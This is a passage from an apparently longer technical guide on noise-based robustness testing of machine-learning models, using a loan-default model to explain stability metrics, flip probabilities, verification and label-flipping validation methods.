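Each run of the loop shows how much performance drops, based on the scores, and how stable the predictions are, based on the predictions alone. *GOTabPFN* (2026), a paper on a model for tables with very many columns, reports both for a data set of 62 samples. Under strong noise, accuracy falls from 98.39% (61 correct answers) to 95.16% (59). In a separate check with five altered copies of each sample, the predicted label changes in at least one copy for 3.23% of samples (two). The percentages look more precise than they are because the data set is so small.

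For models that output a number, Prakash R and colleagues measure stability with the average root perturbed prediction volatility (ArPPV). Let ŷᵢ be the prediction for case i, and ŷᵢₖ the prediction for its k-th noisy copy out of K. The volatility of one case is:

rPPVᵢ = √[ (1/K) × Σₖ (ŷᵢₖ − ŷᵢ)² ]

ArPPV is the average of these values over all n cases:

ArPPV = (1/n) × Σᵢ rPPVᵢ

Suppose one applicant has a predicted risk of 0.10, and four noisy copies give 0.12, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.14. The squared changes average 0.0006, and the square root of that is about 0.024. A second applicant has a predicted risk of 0.30, and the noisy copies give 0.30, 0.31, 0.29 and 0.30, so the same calculation gives about 0.007. The ArPPV is the average of the two results, about 0.016, which means a typical prediction moves by about 1.6 percentage points.

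Squaring gives large changes extra weight. A tester who cares about the worst case can instead record the largest change for each applicant. Prakash R and colleagues measure distance from the original prediction because distance from the true outcome would mix instability with ordinary error. They recommend ArPPV for comparing models, not for judging one model alone. A low value isn't always better, since a model that gives everyone the same risk has an ArPPV of zero.

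### The Wells Fargo study

Prakash R and colleagues tried their methods on the Taiwan data, which cover credit limits, bills and payments from April to September 2005, along with age, sex, education and marital status. They trained a generalised linear model (for a yes-or-no outcome, typically logistic regression), boosted decision trees (XGBoost) and a neural network. They then made 100 noisy copies of each test case. They set the noise level at 5% for numeric features, with extra noise for whole numbers, and the limit for moves between categories at 20%.

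The boosted trees had the best test AUC but also the largest gap between training and test scores, 0.035 compared with 0.027 for the neural network and 0.008 for the linear model. Such a gap can mean that a model has fitted accidents of its training data, which might also make it sensitive to noise. With noise on the numeric features only, the results were:

| Model | Test AUC without noise | ArPPV, same noise size for all cases: correlated / independent | ArPPV, adaptive noise: correlated / independent |
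|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.745 | 0.422 / 0.378 | 0.118 / 0.107 |
| Boosted trees | 0.778 | 0.521 / 0.456 | 0.159 / 0.152 |
| Neural network | 0.765 | 0.499 / 0.426 | 0.149 / 0.139 |

The linear model is the most stable in every column and the boosted trees are the least stable, but the type of noise matters more than the model. Adaptive noise cuts every figure by about two thirds, while the least stable model's figure is at most 42% higher than the most stable model's. ArPPVs from different reports are therefore comparable only if the reports used the same kind of noise. The table also gives no unit. An average change of 0.42 in a probability of default would be very large under 5% noise, so the figures are probably on another scale, such as log-odds.

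The ranking changes when the researchers add noise to the categories as well. The neural network becomes the least stable because it relies more on sex, education and marital status than the other two models do. The boosted trees move to second place, or level with the linear model under adaptive noise. When only the categories get noise, the boosted trees are the most stable.

The 20% limit also restricts which categories can change. With three categorical features and equal weights, the total difference may not exceed 0.6. A change of sex counts as 1, and a change between single and married counts as about 0.97 based on the published default rates, so the limit rules out both. The only changes left are between the three main levels of education and between the marital statuses "married" and "others", which have almost the same default rate. The neural network's fall to last place is therefore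 not evidence of how it responds to a change of sex.

Prakash R and colleagues preferred the boosted trees because they kept the highest AUC on the noisy data, although the AUC of both the boosted trees and the neural network fell more sharply than the linear model's. That is a reasonable choice for a bank that cares about ranking customers correctly, but the study tested one trained model of each type on one data set, so it doesn't show that boosted trees are generally more robust than neural networks.

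To find the source of the instability, the researchers also took the 10% of customers with the most volatile predictions from the boosted trees, compared their features with everyone else's, and then added noise to one feature at a time. The latest bill stood out. As it rises, the trees' predicted risk goes up and down in small jagged steps, while the neural network follows a similar pattern more smoothly. Jagged steps suggest that the model has fitted noise, but a single steep rise may reflect a real threshold, where the model is right to be sensitive. Remedies in *Model Validation Practice in Banking* include shallower trees, stopping training earlier and penalties on complexity. Prakash R and colleagues suggest forcing the predicted risk to move in only one direction as a feature rises, where that makes sense.

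### The flip probability of a linear classifier

For a simple model, the tester can calculate how often noise will change a decision without running any simulation. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and decides by the sign of the total:

s = w·x + b

In a logistic regression with a refusal cutoff, the score s is the applicant's log-odds of default minus the log-odds at the cutoff. If every feature is scaled to a standard deviation of 1 and then gets independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the score becomes s + w·ε, where w is the list of coefficients on the scaled features and ε is the list of errors.

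A weighted sum of independent normal errors is also normal. Here it has mean 0 and variance σ²(w₁² + w₂² + …), so its standard deviation is σ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The decision flips if this error has the opposite sign to s and is larger than |s|. The probability is:

P(flip) = Φ(−|s| / (σ‖w‖))

Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution is below z. With |s| = 1 and ‖w‖ = 2, a noise level of 0.25 gives a probability of Φ(−2), or 2.3%. Doubling the noise to 0.5 raises the probability about sevenfold, to Φ(−1), or 15.9%, which is why a curve can look flat and then turn steep. As the noise increases further, the probability approaches 50%.

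The ratio |s|/‖w‖ is the distance from the case to the decision boundary. Ford and colleagues use the formula in reverse to calculate this distance from the error rate. If a linear model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, the boundary must be about 0.23 away. This distance is also the size of the smallest change an attacker could make to bring the case to the boundary.

Correlated noise changes the result because errors can add up or cancel. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) analyses linear classifiers under Gaussian noise with any pattern of correlation. For two features with equal positive weights, and ‖w‖ = 2 and |s| = 1 as before, an error correlation of 0.8 raises the flip probability at σ = 0.25 from 2.3% to 6.8%. If the weights have opposite signs, the errors mostly cancel and the probability falls almost to zero. The same mechanism explains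 why correlated noise produced higher ArPPV in the Taiwan data, where many bills and payments rise and fall together.

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) extends the formula to classifiers with more than two classes. Because a single error may cross two boundaries at once, the authors can't add up the chances of crossing each one, so they use a normal distribution with several dimensions. For neural networks, they replace the curved boundary with a straight one near each case. This works well when the noise is small and the boundary is nearly straight.

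The alternative is to count flips among random copies. Han and colleagues needed about 10,000 copies per image before the estimates for their image networks settled. With 100 copies and a true flip probability of 2.3%, the standard error for one case is 1.5 percentage points, which is too large to tell a fairly safe case from a very safe one. But the errors largely average out over thousands of cases, so 100 copies can be enough for a figure for the whole test set.

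### Small noise and the curvature of the loss

A similar calculation shows how much small noise raises a model's average loss, the penalty for wrong predictions that training tries to reduce. Near a given input x, a smooth loss L is approximately:

L(x + ε) ≈ L(x) + g·ε + ½ εᵀHε

The vector g contains the slopes of the loss with respect to each feature. The matrix H, called the Hessian, contains the second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change. Noise with mean 0 is as likely to move a feature up as down, so the slope term averages to zero. In the last term, the products of two different errors also average to zero if the errors are independent, while each squared error averages σ². That leaves:

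average loss under noise ≈ L(x) + (σ²/2) × tr(H)

The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the second derivatives on the diagonal of H. *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) gives the formula in this form. The formula implies that noise raises the loss most where the loss curves upwards sharply, and that doubling a small noise level quadruples the increase.

If the linear classifier above is a logistic regression with a cutoff of 0.5 and ‖w‖ = 2, it gives the correct class a probability p of 0.73 for a correctly classified case with |s| = 1. For the usual logarithmic loss, the trace is p(1 − p)‖w‖², or about 0.79. The loss should therefore rise by about 0.025 at σ = 0.25 and by 0.098 at σ = 0.5. The exact rise at σ = 0.5 is about 0.094, so the approximation is still close.

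*Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization* (Bishop, 1995) applies the same expansion to squared error and gets two terms. One depends on the squared slopes of the model's output and is never negative. The other multiplies the model's error by the curvature of its output and can be negative. A little noise can therefore reduce the average loss on some cases, so a small improvement in a noise test is not necessarily a sign of a bug.

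A large network's Hessian is too big to write out, but a tester can estimate its trace. They pick a vector v whose entries are randomly +1 or −1, calculate the slopes of the loss at x and at a point a tiny step along v, and divide the difference by the size of the step. This gives Hv. The dot product of v and Hv, averaged over several random vectors, estimates the trace. *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links* (2024) uses ten vectors per case for a closely related measure of curvature, and its results barely changed with five or twenty.

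The method requires access to the model's slopes, so it doesn't work on a vendor's model that returns only predictions. It also fails for the lender's decision trees. Their output is flat between split points and jumps at each one, so the formula would predict no harm from noise. The lender has to run the simulation for trees.

### Common errors in execution

Adding noise at the wrong point in the data pipeline can make a test meaningless. Many models require features scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and noise of 0.1 is the right size after that step. If the tester adds it before scaling, incomes change by about 10 pence. If the tester adds noise meant to be £2,000 after scaling, each income moves by 2,000 standard deviations. It is safer to add noise in the original units, based on each feature's standard deviation, then fix impossible values and round, and then apply the scaling from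 training. The tester should not recalculate the scaling on the noisy data, because at a noise level of 1 that would shrink the values by about 29% and hide part of the disturbance.

A data error can inflate the standard deviation used to scale the noise. If one of 10,000 incomes is mistyped as £20 million, the standard deviation rises from £20,000 to about £200,000. A noise level of 0.1 then adds errors of about £20,000 to every income instead of £2,000.

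Correcting impossible values can also bias the test. If the noise has a standard deviation of £2,000, an applicant with an income of £1,000 gets a negative income in 31% of copies. Setting those incomes to zero raises the applicant's average income across the copies to about £1,400, which adds a systematic error to the random one. The tester should report how many values they corrected. They also have to recalculate any features that depend on the changed ones. For example, if the model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income, changing only the income makes the two inconsistent.

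Tests often take a shortcut and draw the noise only once per case. *Analytical Moment Regularizer for Gaussian Robust Networks* (2019) defines a case as robust if none of several noisy copies changes the prediction, then uses just one copy to save computation. The result depends on the number of copies. If noise changes a case's prediction 2.3% of the time, the case passes 97.7% of the time with one copy, but only about 10% of the time with 100. The reported share of robust cases therefore can't be interpreted without the number of copies.

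The code in *Enjoy the Silence* also uses one draw at each noise level and adds noise of the same size to every feature. The author plots a smooth curve through the results at 50 levels, which evens out some of the chance variation. A lender that tests a single noise level has no neighbouring points to smooth over, so it needs repeated draws. The blog's code rightly gives all three models the same noisy data. With separate draws, one model could score better because its noise happened to be milder.

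Many language models give different answers to the same input, so the tester should first run the unaltered cases several times and count how many answers change. If 4% change without any noise and 6% change with typing errors, the typing errors account for about 2 of the 6 percentage points.

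## What a noise test shows and what it misses

Suppose the loan model passes its noise test because random income errors of about £2,000 lower the AUC by only 0.01 and change only 2% of decisions, both clearly within the lender's limits. The lender has learned that errors of this kind and size do little harm to this model on loans like those in the test. Managers and reviewers often conclude much more from a pass.

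### "Small changes do not matter"

A random change rarely points in the most harmful direction, and does so even more rarely as the number of features grows. Consider a linear classifier with 10,000 features, the number of pixels in a 100 by 100 grey image. Let |s| = 1 and ‖w‖ = 2, as in the earlier example, and let the noise on each feature have a standard deviation of 0.25.

- Typical length of the noise: 0.25 × √10,000 = 25
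- Share of noisy copies that flip the answer: Φ(−2), or 2.3%
- Length of the shortest change that reaches the boundary: 1 ÷ 2 = 0.5

Someone who knows the weights can therefore flip the answer every time with a change about one fiftieth as long as the noise, even though the noise usually fails to flip it. The score depends only on the part of a change that lies along w. For random noise, that part is a single normal draw with a standard deviation of 0.25, however many features there are. A chosen change lies entirely along w, and if all the weights are the same size, it moves each feature by only 0.005 standard deviations.

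The gap is much smaller for a model with few features. With 20 features, the same noise has a typical length of about 1.1, roughly twice the shortest harmful change. If only income can change, the lender can try every income within a range and find the worst one directly.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this result. If a case lies at distance r from the boundary and the model has d features, a change in a random direction needs a length of roughly √d × r to flip the answer. In the example, that length is 100 × 0.5 = 50, so noise of length 25 seldom flips it. They also considered an attacker who can choose the change, but only within m randomly selected directions. The required length is then about √(d/m) × r. With 100 directions out of 10,000, it falls from 50 to 5, so even limited control over the noise makes it much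 more dangerous.

The results also apply to curved boundaries if the curve is gentle enough. Fawzi and colleagues checked this on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each. They varied the share of directions the attacker could use from 100% down to 1%, and the average length needed to cross the boundary was within 10% of the prediction. A network with very many inputs can therefore do well in a noise test even when its cases lie close to a boundary.

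*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarizes stronger theorems, which state that under certain assumptions about the data, almost every case is either misclassified or very close to an error once the number of features is large enough. Ford and colleagues point out that such proofs typically deal with simple artificial distributions, not real data.

Ford and colleagues also argue that a noise test provides evidence about worst-case changes, because a linear model's flip rate can be used to calculate an input's distance from the decision boundary. To see whether neural networks behave similarly, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time for each test image, then used an attack algorithm to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error it found was close to the linear prediction.

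This link also makes a wide safety margin hard to confirm. Doubling the distance from 0.5 to 1 lowers the flip rate at the same noise level from 2.3% to about 1 in 32,000, which is too low to measure with 100 copies of a case. The prediction can also be far off for a single image. For one photograph of a panda, the linear formula put the nearest error at a distance of 0.246, but Ford and colleagues found an error at 0.189 when they aimed for the wrong class that the noise had produced, and another at 0.024 when they allowed any wrong class.

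However, the size of the smallest change that flips a prediction is a poor guide to the effect of ordinary mistakes. Scher and Trügler (2022), in *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, show that a case can be close to a boundary in a direction that everyday errors almost never take. They describe the errors that are plausible for each case and estimate by random sampling how often the prediction would change. Their example is an insurer that checks each decision this way and sends the fragile ones to staff. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it suits only models with few features. A lender should use random errors to study honest mistakes, and search deliberately for changes that flip the decision if applicants could gain by adjusting their answers.

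### "Failures are rare"

Suppose the lender takes 3,000 different loans, adds one random error to each income and sees no decision change. The true rate of changed decisions may still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^3,000. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3,000) ≈ 0.001

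The lender can therefore say that the rate is below about 0.1%, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of draws. With 20,000 applications a year, a rate of 0.1% would mean 20 changed decisions. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million draws with no changed decisions. A single changed decision among the 3,000 draws would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

The 3,000 draws must come from different loans, because extra noisy copies of the same loans add no borrowers. The bound also applies only to the average rate across applicants. If 1% of applicants have a 5% chance of a changed decision and everyone else has none, the average rate is 0.05%, and 22% of tests with 3,000 loans would have no failures.

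Above all, the bound applies only to the kind of noise used in the test. In the lender's payslip check, 2% of applicants had entered their monthly instead of annual income. For someone earning £30,000, that is an error of £27,500, nearly 14 times the standard deviation of the noise, so the test would almost never produce it. If half of these mistakes change the decision, they affect 1% of all applications, which is ten times the bound.

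Formal verification uses proof, rather than sampling, to determine whether any change within a stated limit can break a rule about the output. In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) distinguish this question from how easily an attacker can find a violation and how often an average user would encounter one. Of the three, random sampling addresses only how often an average user would encounter a violation.

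Random sampling and formal verification can give very different results. Casadio and colleagues trained small networks to recognise clothing and road signs. Random sampling gave a score of 100% on the rule that a small change to an image must change the output only slightly. For networks with ordinary training, a verifier could prove that rule for 0.5% of the clothing images and none of the road signs. A failed proof doesn't always mean that a harmful change exists, since a verifier can also run out of time. But the researchers considered the sampling scores so misleading that they left them out of their detailed analysis.

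Decision trees are easier to verify because they divide the possible inputs into boxes and give one output for each box. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) presents a tool that goes through the possible combinations of boxes across all the trees. The tool was practical for data with few features and models of up to 25 trees with a depth of up to 20.

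The lender may not need a special tool to check income alone. With an applicant's other features fixed, the output can change only at the incomes where a tree splits. If the trees split on income at 200 different values, at most 201 predictions cover every possible income for that applicant. If the model also uses the ratio of debt to income, the lender has to include the splits on that ratio too. Ten features with 200 split points each give about 10²³ combinations, so a verifier needs ways to avoid checking them one by one.

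Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani define robustness to noise as giving the same output for every possible input and every change below a set size. If features can vary continuously, only a constant model can meet this definition, because any other model has inputs so close to a boundary that a tiny change alters the output. A practical proof therefore covers the area around particular cases, such as the lender's test loans, and new applicants need their own proofs. It also covers only changes up to its limit. If the lender proves that errors of up to £5,000 leave a decision unchanged, the proof still excludes about 1.2% of random errors with a standard deviation of £2,000.

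In *On Assessing ML Model Robustness*, Awadid and Robert describe formal proof and sampling tests for Confiance.ai, a French research programme on trustworthy AI. They warn that formal proof may be infeasible for complex models or for models without a formal specification. In their process for sampling tests, if the model narrowly misses its limit, the tester may reduce the noise until the model passes. This is a good way to find how much noise the model tolerates, but the model has still failed at the original level.

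### "It will hold in use"

Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers. In 2019, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a set of test photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, at five levels of severity. Researchers hoped that models that handled these corruptions would also handle natural distribution shift, such as photographs taken in different places or with different cameras.

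Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested that hope on 204 models under 213 conditions. Accurate models tend to score well on every test set, so the researchers first removed the effect of ordinary accuracy. They fitted a curve, β, that predicts a standard model's accuracy on the new photographs from its accuracy on the original ones, and defined:

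effective robustness = accuracy on new photographs − β(accuracy on original photographs)

Suppose models with 80% accuracy on the original photographs usually get 70% on the new ones. A model that gets 80% and 73% then has an effective robustness of 3 points.

Effective robustness to artificial corruptions correlated only weakly (0.24) with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs gathered to reproduce the original test set. For robustness to deliberate attacks, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average, but none was consistently good across the natural shifts.

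A more recent study seems to contradict this. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, examined models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared scores on artificially corrupted images with scores on photographs taken in real bad weather and at night, and found a correlation of 0.759. The strength of the relationship depended heavily on the condition:

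| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions together | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores without removing the effect of ordinary accuracy, so part of the correlation may only reflect that better models score better on every test. The correlation is still useful for choosing between models, but Taori and colleagues provide better evidence on whether a corruption test adds anything to the ordinary test score. A developer cannot use either correlation to predict how far a particular model's score will fall. The table also shows that artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a corruption named after a real condition is not necessarily the best predictor of performance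 in that condition.

Ordinary accuracy also explains part of large models' apparent advantage. In *CNS-Bench* (2025), larger image classifiers lost less accuracy under disturbances. But within one family of models, the larger ones did slightly worse after the researchers adjusted for accuracy on undisturbed images (a partial correlation of −0.358). *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of models that handle both images and text, also found that robustness did not follow from the number of parameters.

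The ordinary score is not always a reliable guide either. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) reports tests of models that classify actions from video and sound. When the researchers added wind noise to the sound or blurred the video, the ranking of the methods changed. This is a good reason to test a system with wind noise and blur if it will encounter them in use, although the disturbances in these tests were artificial.

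In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and changes in spacing lowered the accuracy of even the largest language models by several points, and commercial frontier models were about as sensitive as open ones. Paraphrases written by a language model lowered accuracy much less and sometimes raised it. The models may cope well with rewording, or the paraphrasing may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language.

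Real edits can have a smaller effect than artificial errors. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) replaced passages in reading tests with later versions of the same Wikipedia text. Scores for 16 older language models fell by only 0.2% to 1.5%, though much larger models made some of the same errors. The location of the edit mattered more than its type. The sentence with the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the answerable questions where an edit made at least one model fail, compared with 71.5% of those where every model stayed correct. A test that alters a few words at random will often leave that sentence unchanged.

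Real inputs can also contain several disturbances at once. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) covers four language models and the effects of typing errors and phrasing typical of people who speak English as a second language. On tasks with a fixed set of answers, the combined harm was usually about equal to or smaller than the sum of the separate harms. On open-ended tasks, the combined harm varied between models and scoring methods, so testing each disturbance separately may not predict the result for a user whose writing contains both.

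*Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports results for general-purpose models trained in advance on many tables. The models scored lower under natural shift on data about home-equity credit, childhood lead exposure and voting. Those trained on real tables had the highest scores after the shift but also the largest average fall in AUC, about 0.019. A lender that chose the model with the smallest fall could therefore have ended up with one that scored lower after the shift.

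Two models with the same test score may respond differently to a shift. Suppose the lender trains its model twice with different random seeds and gets an AUC of 0.80 both times. One model may rely mainly on income, the other on employer and postcode. The first model's performance will drop more if incomes become less reliable, and the second's will drop more if a large employer closes. In 2020, a team led by Alexander D'Amour at Google called this problem underspecification, because the training data and the test score don't determine which of many equally good models the developers get. The team found that models differing only in their random seed could have nearly identical test scores but behave differently under stress tests.

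*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) compared five training runs with different seeds on data pooled from several sources. When the relationship between source and outcome changed, accuracy for the worst-served group before the change did not reliably predict accuracy for that group afterwards. With only five runs, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.88 to stand out from chance. Even so, the lender should repeat the noise test on several training runs before launch to see how much the result varies.

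### "Stable means good"

A model that gives every applicant the same risk is useless, but it is perfectly stable because its output never changes. Weak models also gain some stability from responding less to their inputs. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) tested models that predict where road users will be a few seconds later. It set aside the 15% of traffic scenes with the most irrelevant road users, removed those road users and compared the models' errors on the edited scenes with their errors on ordinary scenes. The errors below are the distance between the true final position and the closest of six predictions.

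| Model | Ordinary scenes | Altered scenes | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive model | 11.4 m | 12.8 m | 12% |
| AutoBot | 2.6 m | 3.3 m | 27% |
| SceneTransformer | 4.4 m | 5.5 m | 23% |
| Wayformer | 2.4 m | 2.9 m | 21% |
| MTR | 3.2 m | 3.9 m | 21% |

The naive model has by far the largest errors, and its percentage increase is the smallest because it had little accuracy to lose. It receives no information about surrounding road users, so removing them cannot affect it, and its 12% increase must come from other differences between the scenes. Some of the increase for the other models probably has the same cause. Navarro and colleagues score quality and stability separately, which prevents a weak model from looking good on stability alone. However, they trained each model only once per test, so small differences between the four better models could be due to the random seed.

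Casadio and colleagues found a similar gap between stability and correctness. They trained one network that classifies images of clothing to limit how fast its output could change. The verifier could then prove for all the test images that small changes to the image moved the output only slightly, but it could prove for only 34% of them that the correct class still scored highest.

An unchanged answer can also hide a loss of confidence. In *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, Sui, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models multiple-choice questions about images with 19 types of corruption. Some models kept the same answer but assigned it a lower probability. Mild corruption sometimes raised accuracy because some wrong answers happened to become right, even though the overall pattern of probabilities got worse. Testers should therefore save the predicted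 probabilities as well as the decisions.

Instability isn't always a fault. Suppose a model's predicted risk jumps when an applicant's debt payments pass 40% of income. Predictions for applicants close to that level will look unstable in a noise test, but borrowers above it may really default more often.

A partial dependence plot helps to tell a real jump from one that the model has learned from accidents in its training data. The lender picks a value for the feature, gives that value to every applicant in a sample, leaves their other features alone and averages the predicted risks. It repeats this for a range of values and plots the averages. For a model f and a value v, each point on the plot is:

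PD(v) = (1/n) × Σᵢ f(v, other features of applicant i)

Small jagged steps, as in the Wells Fargo study, suggest that the model has fitted noise. A single jump may be real, especially at a value that matters outside the model, but the lender should check it against outcomes on loans left out of training. Suppose 20 of 500 borrowers just below the 40% level defaulted, and 45 of 500 just above it. The default rates are 4% and 9%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 2 to 8 points, so the data support a real difference. The lender can also retrain the model on different samples of loans, because a real jump should stay near 40% while accidental ones tend to move or disappear.

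The average shown in the plot can be flat even though every prediction is sensitive to income, if a higher income lowers the predicted risk for half the applicants and raises it for the other half. Drawing a separate line for each applicant reveals this. The method can also create unrealistic applicants, such as someone with an income of £150,000 and the debts, employer and postcode of someone on £20,000, and the model's output for them may mean little.

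A correct jump can still lead to wrong decisions when the data contain errors. If default really becomes more likely at 40%, smoothing the jump would make the model less accurate for everyone who reports their income correctly. It would be better to ask applicants near that level for a payslip.

### Which disturbances healthcare researchers test

A claim that a model is "robust" can refer to many different tests. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare*, examined 274 studies and sorted the kinds of robustness they addressed into eight groups:

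- disturbed inputs
- missing data
- wrong labels
- imbalanced data, where one outcome is much rarer than another
- the selection and extraction of features
- the choice and training of the model
- new populations or settings
- deliberate attacks

The reviewers counted 526 combinations of model, data type and kind of robustness, because a single study could cover several. Disturbed inputs, which include random noise, were the most common kind, with 142 (27%). Imbalanced data was the least common, with 15 (3%), although many medical conditions are rare, as default is among the lender's borrowers. The review included only studies that addressed robustness in some form, so these figures don't show how often developers of medical models test it.

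The choice of test also depended on the type of data and model. Missing data was the most common subject in work on clinical records, where it made up 20% of the combinations, and wrong labels were the most common in work on images, at 23%. The reviewers found tests of deliberate attacks only for deep learning, where they made up 15% of the combinations. About 90% of those tests used images, and only one study attacked the text of clinical notes.

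## Adding noise to training data, labels or weights

The noise tests described so far change the inputs to a finished model. If the lender instead adds noise to its 30,000 training loans and fits a new model, the result describes the training procedure, meaning the type of model, its settings and how well they suit the data.

Adding noise to the training features helps to show how much inaccurate records harm a model. Suppose the lender adds random errors to the incomes in the training loans, fits a new model and scores it on unaltered test loans. If the AUC barely falls, more accurate incomes would probably not have improved the original model much. Training on noisy incomes also makes a model rely less on income. For a straight line fitted to one feature, a noise level of σ multiplies the slope by about 1/(1 + σ²), so a noise level of 0.1 reduces the slope by 1% and 0.5 reduces it by 20%.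 A finished model can't reduce its reliance on income, so the same errors may do more harm when they appear only after training.

### Flipping labels and training again

A label is the recorded answer for a training case, here "defaulted" or "repaid". Zhang, Barr and colleagues (2019), in *Perturbed Model Validation*, proposed changing some labels on purpose to find out whether a type of model is too simple or too flexible for its data. The steps are:

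1. Choose a share r of the cases in each class at random and flip their labels.
2. Train a new model on the altered labels.
3. Measure how often its output matches the altered labels on those same training cases.
4. Repeat with r at 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 0.50, and fit a straight line to the results.

A steep fall in accuracy is a good sign here, although it would be a bad one in a noise test on a finished model. To see why, suppose the new model learns the same rule that it would have learned from the original labels, and that this rule matches a share a of them. The model now matches the altered label wherever the rule was right and the label stayed the same, and also wherever the rule was wrong and the label flipped:

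training accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = a − r(2a − 1)

For a = 0.95, the slope is −0.9, so flipping 20% of the labels lowers training accuracy from 95% to 77%. For a = 0.7, the slope is −0.4. A model that memorises every label, including the wrong ones, stays at 100% training accuracy, so its slope is 0.

A model that guesses at random also has a slope of 0, because it matches half the labels no matter how many the lender flips. A flat line can therefore mean that the model is far too flexible or far too simple. Accuracy on the original labels distinguishes the two cases, because it is 100% for the memorising model and 50% for the guessing model.

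The slope can also mislead when one outcome is rare. If 5% of borrowers default, a model that predicts repayment for every borrower has a = 0.95 and a slope of −0.9, which looks excellent. The lender can avoid this by calculating accuracy separately for defaulters and repayers and averaging the two. The useless model then scores 50% at every noise level.

Zhang and colleagues tried the method on four real data sets: 569 breast-cancer cases, 32,561 records from the Adult data set, 61,108 positions from the game Connect Four, and 14,780 images of handwritten zeros and ones. They also used three artificial data sets with known patterns. In one, a straight line separates the two classes. A straight-line classifier had the steepest slope, whereas ten-fold cross-validation favoured a more flexible model. The slope therefore identified the true shape of the pattern, but the flexible model was slightly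 more accurate on held-out cases (96% compared with 94%).

The researchers also used the slope to choose the depth of a decision tree. This gave depths of 2, 5 and 16 for the cancer, Adult and Connect Four data, close to the 3, 7 and 17 from cross-validation. In five repeated runs on the cancer data, the slope gave a depth of 3 every time, while cross-validation gave 3, 3, 11, 7 and 9. When the researchers removed the depth limit, the trees reached 100% training accuracy at every noise level, so the slope was exactly 0 on all three data sets.

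### Scoring against the original labels

An older method already dealt with the ambiguity of a flat line. In 1993, Grossman and Lapedes, in *Use of Bad Training Data For Better Predictions*, described the "noise sensitivity signature", which follows three quantities as the share of flipped labels rises:

- how often the new models match the original labels
- how often they match the altered labels they were trained on
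- how often two models disagree when they come from different random flips at the same noise level

When some labels are flipped, a model that keeps to the same rule still matches the original labels better than the altered ones, while a model that memorises matches the altered labels better. Grossman and Lapedes advise making the model simpler if it matches the altered labels better when 20% or fewer are flipped. If it still matches the original labels clearly better at 30% or more, the developer can safely make it more complex. A well-chosen model scores just slightly lower on the altered labels than on the original ones, up to a high noise level.

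They tested the idea on artificial data from a small neural network with five hidden units, the processing units between its inputs and output. Other networks learned its behaviour from examples. Networks with one or two hidden units predicted best when trained on 400 examples, at 81%, while those with three or four were best with 1,024 examples, at 90%. The right level of complexity depends on the amount of data as well as the task.

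The experiment also shows a drawback of holding back data to choose a model. If a developer had set aside about 300 of the 1,024 examples and trained on the remaining 700, they would have chosen two hidden units. A network of that size reached only 86% even when trained on all 1,024. The signature avoids this problem because it uses every example for training, but it requires dozens of training runs and someone has to judge the curves by eye.

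Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2023), in *Model Validation Using Mutated Training Labels*, reduced the work to two training runs and one number. Their method, Mutation Validation, succeeds Perturbed Model Validation and comes from largely the same team. The developer trains one model on the original labels and another after flipping a share r of them, usually 20%. The score is:

m = (1 − 2r)A + B − C + r

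A is the accuracy of the flipped-label model on the original labels, B is the accuracy of the ordinary model on the original labels, and C is the accuracy of the flipped-label model on the altered labels. All three use training data. If both models learn the same rule, A and B both equal a, C equals a − r(2a − 1), and the formula simplifies to m = a. If both memorise, A is 1 − r while B and C are 1, so m = 1 − 2r + 2r². With 20% of labels flipped, four simple cases look like this:

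| What the model does | Accuracy on altered labels | Accuracy on original labels | Slope | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns a rule that is 95% right | 77% | 95% | −0.9 | 0.95 |
| Learns a rule that is 70% right | 62% | 70% | −0.4 | 0.70 |
| Guesses at random | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Memorises every label | 100% | 80% | 0 | 0.68 |

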